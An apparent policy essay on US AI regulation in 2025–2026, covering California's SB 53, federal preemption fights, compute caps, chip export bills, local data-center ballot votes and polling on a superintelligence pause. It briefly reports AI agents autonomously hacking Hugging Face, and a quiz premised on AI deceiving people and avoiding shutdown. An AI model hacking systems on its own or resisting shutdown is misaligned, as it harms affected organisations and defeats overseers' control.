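A legislator could drop a popular clause for good reasons. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to address this dilemma because it makes companies reveal what they know about the risks, which lawmakers can use to write stricter rules later. They call it a "critical first step" and say California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better incident reporting. Some of the writers have close ties to the law, however, including Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group and now works at Anthropic.

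Disclosure can also discourage companies from backsliding. Anthropic argued that, without a legal requirement, competition could push developers to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs. SB 53 lets a company lower its own standards, but not secretly.

The polls also do not show that voters would have rejected the compromise. A person who wants audits may still prefer a law without them to no law, and none of the polls on SB 1047 offered that choice. Verasight found that 89% of respondents supported independent review, but did not ask them who would pay for it or whether enough qualified auditors existed.

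Whether SB 53 leads to stronger laws depends partly on how other states use it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But in New York, a law modeled on SB 53 replaced a stronger bill. Bores said the final deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". New York's law does go further than SB 53 on the reporting deadline, the new office and fines for repeat violations, but not on unsafe releases.

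### What the laws have produced so far

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied because it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. SB 53 holds each company to the wording of its own framework, so disputes like this are likely.

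The public can't yet see how many incidents companies have reported. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is due in January 2027. A separate summary of whistleblower reports is due on the same schedule. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies under the whistleblower clause, so there may be few of these reports. New York's law has produced nothing yet, and its first annual report is due in 2028.

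The largest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that Wiener blamed the choice of a narrower law. SB 53 likely did not apply because most of its definition of an incident does not cover a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act listed a model acting on its own as a possible incident, so they would have been more likely to require a report.

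Companies and officials then moved toward stricter rules. In August, OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. This is roughly what Culpepper would predict once an issue becomes prominent. But the hack also gave officials new evidence of danger, which might have led them to act even if the public had paid no attention.

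Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two further California laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027. A company's decision to use one of these auditors can count as evidence if someone later sues the company. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. As Moses notes, California bills usually take effect the January after they pass unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so an audit requirement passed in 2027 would normally bind companies only from 2028.

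## The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law can set a floor, as the minimum wage does, and leave states free to require more. It can also set a ceiling, as with airline fares, which states may not regulate at all. From May 2025 to September 2026, members of Congress repeatedly proposed a ceiling on state AI laws, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Defenders of the state laws only had to stop Congress from acting, which was easier than getting a new law enacted, as the supporters of SB 1047 had tried to do.

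### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

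Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), from the children's media advocacy group Common Sense Media, quotes the group's founder as saying that a ban on state AI laws "is not a budget matter". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the budget requirement by making the moratorium a condition for receiving some federal broadband money.

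Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 77 organizations led by Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn was the most important senator at the end. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying that the wording could still let technology companies exploit children and artists, and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

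That margin makes the opposition look broader than it was. Once Blackburn pulled out, the clause was going to lose, and senators who favored it had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the clause, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

### An executive order instead of a law

Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and gave up in early December 2025. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose part of their remaining broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt child-safety laws.

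A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, the following spring, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from pursuing similar laws, but that would be hard to detect.

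### Federal rules in exchange for state ones

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced some of the blocked state regulation with federal requirements for the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

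The sponsors disliked calling all of this preemption. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists three frontier AI laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as laws that the draft would "federalize". It lists as preempted only a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. But Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's language could preempt all three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the three laws, which is true only in the sense that similar duties would have continued under federal law.

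Trahan's office called the arrangement "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The comparison is only partly right, because the Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits on most factories and power plants, while the draft would have let states enforce the federal standard but not set stricter ones.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Seven weeks later, its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's safety provisions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the new bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and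 incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases of it.

This was a real concession to consumer and child-safety groups, but not to people worried about losing control of AI. Laws on training data and watermarks would now survive. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted, and does not mention a three-year limit.

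In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, though the negotiators had not published a text. Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. All three had voted to remove the moratorium in 2025, so that vote evidently did not commit a senator to opposing preemption in general. In October, a draft bill by Anthropic leaked that would also have overridden some state laws. The company promised to rewrite part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

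The bills that followed in November and December took the opposite approach.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it would offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget clause, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
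| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | A duty to guard against catastrophic risks, and a power to block models |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, November and December 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Government evaluations and a power to block models |

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it left room for her state to set safeguards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that none of the three main frontier bills now preempts stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan had moved from broad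 preemption to narrow preemption to none in less than six months.

### What voters want from states and from Congress

Common Sense Media's poll is the only one cited here about the moratorium itself. Echelon Insights, the firm co-founded by Kristen Soltis Anderson, surveyed 1,022 voters for it, and 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Republicans opposed the ban by 50% to 31%, even though their party had written the provision.

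In the same survey, 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That is 22 points more than opposed the clause, which gives some idea of how much a slogan can add. The survey also found that 52% said the clause made them less likely to support the budget bill, against 15% who said more likely. Questions like this tend to exaggerate the effect of a single issue, because people who already dislike a bill can say that almost anything in it makes them like it less.

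For the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district in mid-May, about three weeks before the draft came out. Fifty-six percent opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk from AI. However, the sponsor campaigns against large technology companies and was already attacking Obernolte, and few people will say they want to weaken a law against catastrophes. Forty-three percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who weakened those laws, compared with 53% for weakening rules on chatbots and 56% for speeding up data center permits without local input. Catastrophic risk moved the fewest people even though the questions on all three subjects were equally loaded.

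Other polls seem to show more support for federal rules. In the California Chamber of Commerce's 2024 poll, Rosenblatt found that 51% of respondents thought AI safety policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. But a month later, the poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball found that Californians leaned toward state rules.

| Poll | Federal authority | State authority | What the question said about Congress |
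|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, California, August 2024 | 51% | 25% | Nothing |
| AIPI with Ball, California, September 2024 | 34% | 47% | California would lead if Congress stayed inactive |
| AI Policy Institute, national, June 2026 | 16% would bar states from regulating | 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely | 50% would let states act until Congress passed a law |

The Chamber asked its question right after its hostile description of SB 1047, which probably put some respondents off state regulation. That can't fully explain the result, because Annenberg's national sample also favored federal leadership by a wide margin.

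A more important difference is what respondents assumed about Congress. The Chamber's poll asked where AI policy is best handled, so respondents could reasonably picture a competent federal law. The joint poll asked respondents to consider a Congress that does nothing. Support for leaving AI to the federal government was 17 points lower in the joint poll, even though that poll gave respondents a reason to choose federal rules, the confusion of a "patchwork" of state laws. The polls differed in other ways, so the mention of an inactive Congress may not explain the whole gap.

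Most voters therefore seem to hold a fairly consistent view that the federal government should regulate AI and that states should do it in the meantime. 73% also told Common Sense Media they would be happy with both levels of government regulating it. A question that makes people choose one level doesn't capture this.

The June 2026 poll fits the same reading, though AIPI stressed that 70% wanted states to keep some role. It reached that figure by adding the 50% who wanted states to act until Congress did to the 20% who wanted lasting state authority. It could equally have added the 50% to the 16% who would bar state rules immediately, and reported that 66% could accept federal law replacing state law at some point. Both totals depend on the 50%, and AIPI did not ask them whether states could go further once a federal law existed.

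On this evidence, the public clearly opposed the 2025 moratorium, which blocked state laws and put nothing in their place. Opinion on the Obernolte and Trahan draft is much less clear, because the draft came with federal safety rules, roughly the condition that half of voters set. The November and December bills give states lasting authority to go further, an arrangement that only 20% chose in the closest available survey question.

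### The case for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a safety rule in only three states protects people unevenly, because people in all 50 states use a model built in one. They also argued that companies following dozens of different laws spend money on compliance that could have gone into the product, and that this burden is heaviest for small firms. The training-data law that the draft would have preempted, for example, applies to developers of every size.

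Another version of the argument concerns democratic accountability. If the leading developers follow California's rules everywhere because that is simpler, California legislators are in effect regulating AI for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out.

The worry about a patchwork of differing state laws is weaker for frontier safety laws, because the New York and California laws are so alike that the large companies they mainly cover can easily comply with both. It is stronger for the many state bills on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes, but the FRONTIER Act would not have overridden most of those.

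Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. If Congress wrote weak rules, or good rules that went out of date, no state could fix them. The three-year limit partly answered this objection, since it would have forced Congress to return to the subject, but three years is a long time in AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised against passing it. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

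### Why preemption kept failing

Public opinion does not explain the Senate's 2025 vote very well. Voters presumably disliked the moratorium as much on May 22, when the House passed it, as on July 1, when the Senate removed it. Few voters were probably following closely, since even a member of Congress voted for the clause without knowing it was there.

More changed among organized opponents in those six weeks. The Republican governors sent their letter on June 27, four days before the vote, and it gave Republican senators a respectable reason to break with the White House. Governors and attorneys general also had a direct interest, because the moratorium would have taken away powers they were using. But the attorneys general had written before the House voted, and the House passed the bill anyway. Child-safety groups probably had the most influence on the final result. Blackburn named children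 first among the people the deal failed to protect, and most later attempts at preemption made some exception for child safety.

Neither Blackburn nor Greene cited polls when explaining their positions. Greene said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that restricting the states was dangerous. Politicians rarely admit to following polls, so this is weak evidence that polls didn't influence them. Blackburn's position, that states should be free to act until Congress does, is also the one that half of voters chose a year later. Public opinion may have made it safe for Republicans to vote against the clause without prompting them to do so.

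Reconciliation gave the moratorium its best chance, because 50 senators and the vice president could have passed it. It also gave opponents an unusual opportunity to remove the moratorium from the bill, because any senator can demand votes on amendments at the end of the debate. Without that rule, senators might have had to accept the moratorium or reject the president's entire budget.

The 2026 changes to the Obernolte and Trahan proposal are better evidence than its failure to pass, because most bills in Congress fail anyway. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as pending in committee. Before the June draft appeared, Carson's group was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The sponsors then spent seven weeks taking feedback and narrowed the preemption clause, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public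 Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, said the narrower preemption had eased earlier concerns, according to Capitol Releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation kept up the pressure in July with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, because the bill still preempted state safeguards. By November Trahan had given way on preemption too. AI incidents over the summer may have helped, since both Jacobs and her co-sponsor Don Beyer referred to them when they released their outline. But the change looks more like a win for organized groups than for the median voter, because advocacy groups had asked for it, while most voters had not asked for states to keep their authority once Congress acted.

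The difficulty of passing anything through the Senate has so far protected the state laws. It now also hinders the bills that would build on them, because a frontier safety law outside the budget process would ordinarily need 60 votes. In addition, the senators negotiating the Senate's own draft in September still wanted to override the states.

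## Compute limits and votes on data centers

A compute limit would cap the computing power, or compute, that anyone could use to train or run an AI model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute to decide which developers have duties, but neither law limits it. Polls on such limits are hard to find. The closest evidence of public opinion is about exports of AI chips, which Congress may restrict in its annual defense bill, and data centers, which voters in dozens of places restricted on November 3, 2026.

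### How a compute limit would work

A developer can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will take to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the numbers the model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator could require developers to report any training run above such a threshold, or could forbid it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.

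A regulator would need a way to check developers' figures. Cloud providers could report customers who rent enough chips for long enough to pass the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a rule like this for foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A customer could evade such a rule by splitting the work among several providers or buying its own chips.

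Chip tracking would help with privately owned chips. A chip can reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A regulator that knew where most advanced chips were could look for clusters large enough to break the cap.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, a few companies make nearly all of them, and officials can count the chips and block access to them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control. A cap on computing power would also take effect before a dangerous model existed, whereas safety testing works only if the tester recognizes the danger, and an off switch works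 only if someone uses it in time.

Critics answer that compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when people use it, which doesn't increase its training compute. Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

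Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same performance with one sixty-fourth of the compute after four years. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but the lower cap would eventually restrict universities and ordinary businesses. Any country that refused a cap could also overtake those that adopted one.

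The SAFE AI Act includes limits on the inputs to AI development, but polls give little indication of how voters would react. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 report gives results by party for 15 measures, and none of them is a compute cap, a reporting threshold or chip tracking. Pollsters would struggle to ask about a cap, since few people know what 10²⁶ operations can do. People would understand a question about limiting how powerful AI can become, but pollsters would learn little from the answers about support for limiting compute to achieve that.

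### Chip exports and the defense bill

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips but don't cap how much compute a buyer can use. In the AIPI poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI software and hardware from adversaries. This 11-point gap between the parties was the widest in the survey, but the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 10 points.

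When asked in general terms about keeping AI from US adversaries, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans were in favor. When the question named export controls, support was 16 points lower among Democrats but only 2 points lower among Republicans. The two questions differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the mechanism itself made some Democrats less supportive. Democrats were also less supportive than Republicans of testing by government experts, so some may have been thinking about who would be in charge.

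On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree before three of them could join the annual defense bill:

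- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely, in data centers abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

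Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so these provisions have a much better chance of passing than a separate AI bill. But they could still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from that year's defense bill. The plan to add the three bills dates from July 2026, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). As of early December, Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

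The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to a compute limit, because a government enforcing a cap would need to know where chips were. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China, so tracking would already be useful against smuggling. But the act covers only chips that leave the United States, so an American developer could still buy as many as it liked, and nothing in the package would cap what it trained. The act's supporters mainly want to stay ahead of China. That goal is different from keeping AI under human control and may sometimes conflict with it.

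### What voters did on November 3

Data centers are the only part of the AI industry that many Americans have been able to vote on directly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 and reports that the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The totals depend on what counts as a data center measure. Lundry's tracker, in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes some rules that were written to stop a data center but apply more broadly.

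These are some of the results in Lundry's analysis:

| Place | What the measure did | Share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Makes very large data centers that seek a tax break post a bond first | 87% |
| Alhambra, California | Locked in the city's ban | 83%, before the count was complete |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Overturned four rezonings covering about 546 acres | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | Threw out the village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
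| Grove City, Ohio | Requires a public vote on large developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Adopted zoning, the township's only way to get a say over a planned data center | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Would have required independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects | About 25% |

Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over any project above $450 million on undeveloped parts of an industrial site. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that the city council had been considering an $8 billion data center campus there. Earlier in the year, voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centers by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

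Exit polls on data centers were close to the vote. NBC and CBS each found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and 73% voted for restrictions. By contrast, support for background checks had fallen more than 30 points between national polls and the ballot in Maine. Many of the data center measures created new bans, and those passed too, so voters weren't simply rejecting change.

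The comparison makes the polls look a little more reliable than they are, because these places were not typical. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so those came from towns where opponents had already organized. Most residents also lose little by refusing a data center. The town gives up some jobs and tax revenue, but they can still use AI that runs elsewhere. Safety rules that delayed a useful model or raised its price, however, would affect the people voting for them.

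Results also varied by type of measure. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project and 71% on bans above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts of power. It averaged only 51% on five procedural rules that never mentioned data centers, or 57% without the town of Harwood. Most proposals for overseeing AI are also procedural. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of powerful AI systems, while three quarters of Harwood's 430 voters rejected independent review of industrial projects. Harwood is one small town voting on a different subject, but its vote suggests that independent review may be less popular on a ballot than in a poll.

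### The reasons people gave

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of AI data centers in their area to give their reasons in their own words (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five were worried about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about economic effects, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

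Lundry reports that in another survey, by TrueDot.ai in late October, voters' most common concern about data centers was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in finding that people object more to electricity bills than to AI. But Gallup, which had no such sponsor, also found that AI was a secondary reason for objecting to data centers.

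Campaigners also talked mostly about local harms. Mahoney quotes an organizer in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door, and who objected that companies were choosing sites in predominantly Black communities. Monterey Park's campaign was about air, drinking water, health and utility rates. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organizer describes anger in rural counties at tax breaks for data centers while schools were closing.

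Some observers saw the votes as a broader protest against the technology industry. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents them as a fight against "tech oligarchs". The TrueDot survey gives this some support, because 28% said a feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Wanting politicians to listen is a wish for control in the sense of having a say, which many Americans also want when AI makes decisions about them. People can want this without having any view on whether AI might escape its developers' control.

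### Whether the votes were about AI

AIPI's paired questions give the strongest evidence that people oppose data centers partly because they fear AI. When the data centers came with safeguards on their AI systems rather than no AI rules, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38%, and the share who would allow them rose from 21% to 47%. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. None of these would save water or lower an electric bill, so the rules on AI apparently changed the answers of about a fifth of voters.

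Some respondents may have been reacting to the job protections or to the general idea of a regulated project. AIPI also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but those figures appear to come from a third question, where the only alternative was a data center without guardrails, not a ban. A useful follow-up poll would ask about a data center that pays for its own power and water. If that condition shifted answers by more than 19 points, utility bills would look like the bigger issue.

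Gallup's comparison with nuclear power also suggests that opposition to data centers is more than routine opposition to building. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant in a question with parallel wording. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that people rarely had only one reason for their view, and that close to 80% of both supporters and opponents considered all five factors it listed, including AI development. But the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

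Most of the other evidence favors the local explanation. In a Stockton University poll cited by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People who wanted to slow AI down would have little reason to oppose nearby data centers more than distant ones. Ohio is a partial exception. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

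Opposition to data centers also grew while pessimism about AI did not. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey conducted in February and March, 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61%, but the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%.

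In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, people with very different views of AI had similar views of data centers. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers. The age differences are more consistent with the idea that opposition to data centers reflects pessimism about AI, because adults under 30 were more pessimistic about AI and more opposed to data centers than older adults.

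Opposition to data center construction was 49% in Annenberg's survey and 71% in Gallup's, which were taken at about the same time. Only Gallup's question mentioned AI, but that may not explain the 22-point gap, because Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and a little under 75% in Gallup's. Annenberg's respondents may also have had AI in mind, since they had just answered several questions about it.

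The votes therefore look mostly like opposition to local development, with distrust of AI adding to the majorities. Those majorities were so large that the votes would probably have gone the same way in most places without that distrust.

Enough local bans on data centers could still act as a crude limit on compute, whatever voters intended. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warned that the effect on AI capacity could be substantial, and several winning candidates for governor had called for statewide pauses on construction. So far, however, a developer that loses one site can look for another, and a town that refuses a data center gains no power to correct or stop a model running elsewhere.

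Even the common limit of 25 megawatts per site only loosely restricts computing power. Ballotpedia describes a planned campus for OpenAI and Oracle that would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, 140 times as much. But 25 megawatts could power roughly 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and at typical efficiency those chips would pass SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than six months.

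## A ban or pause on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence, unlike a compute limit, would restrict AI by what it can do, regardless of the hardware. A pause would stop developers from building more advanced AI until they or a regulator had met some condition, such as proof of safety. Americans support these ideas by wide margins in some polls and reject them by wide margins in others. Much of the difference comes from which alternative the poll offers.

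### The Future of Life Institute survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey on the subject in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through a panel from September 29 to October 5, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

Few people have a settled idea of what superintelligence is, so the survey first described it, under the name "superhuman AI", as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including designing better AI. Respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

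Respondents then rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Some 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least a third must have accepted both. When asked how it should be developed, 30% said never, and about 34% said only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were content with normal business processes or wanted it as quickly as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

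Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the first two groups to get its main figure of 64%. That is a fair total for people who oppose building superhuman AI now, but only the 30% rejected it permanently.

FLI also reports that only 5% support the status quo, which it describes as fast, unregulated development, but this counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". About 11% chose normal business processes, which some of them may have thought was the status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people who were unsure.

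In another part of the survey, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both. Someone could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterward, but these answers don't show which policy people would choose if they could have only one. Regulating AI like ordinary software also got more support than the pause, which suggests many respondents approved of almost any kind of regulation.

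People who scored well on a quiz about AI were more worried than those who scored badly, and 79% of them thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about AI's dangers had an advantage. The gap therefore doesn't show that knowledge leads people to oppose superintelligence. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

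### A prohibition with conditions

Along with the survey, FLI released a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who disagree on much else, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

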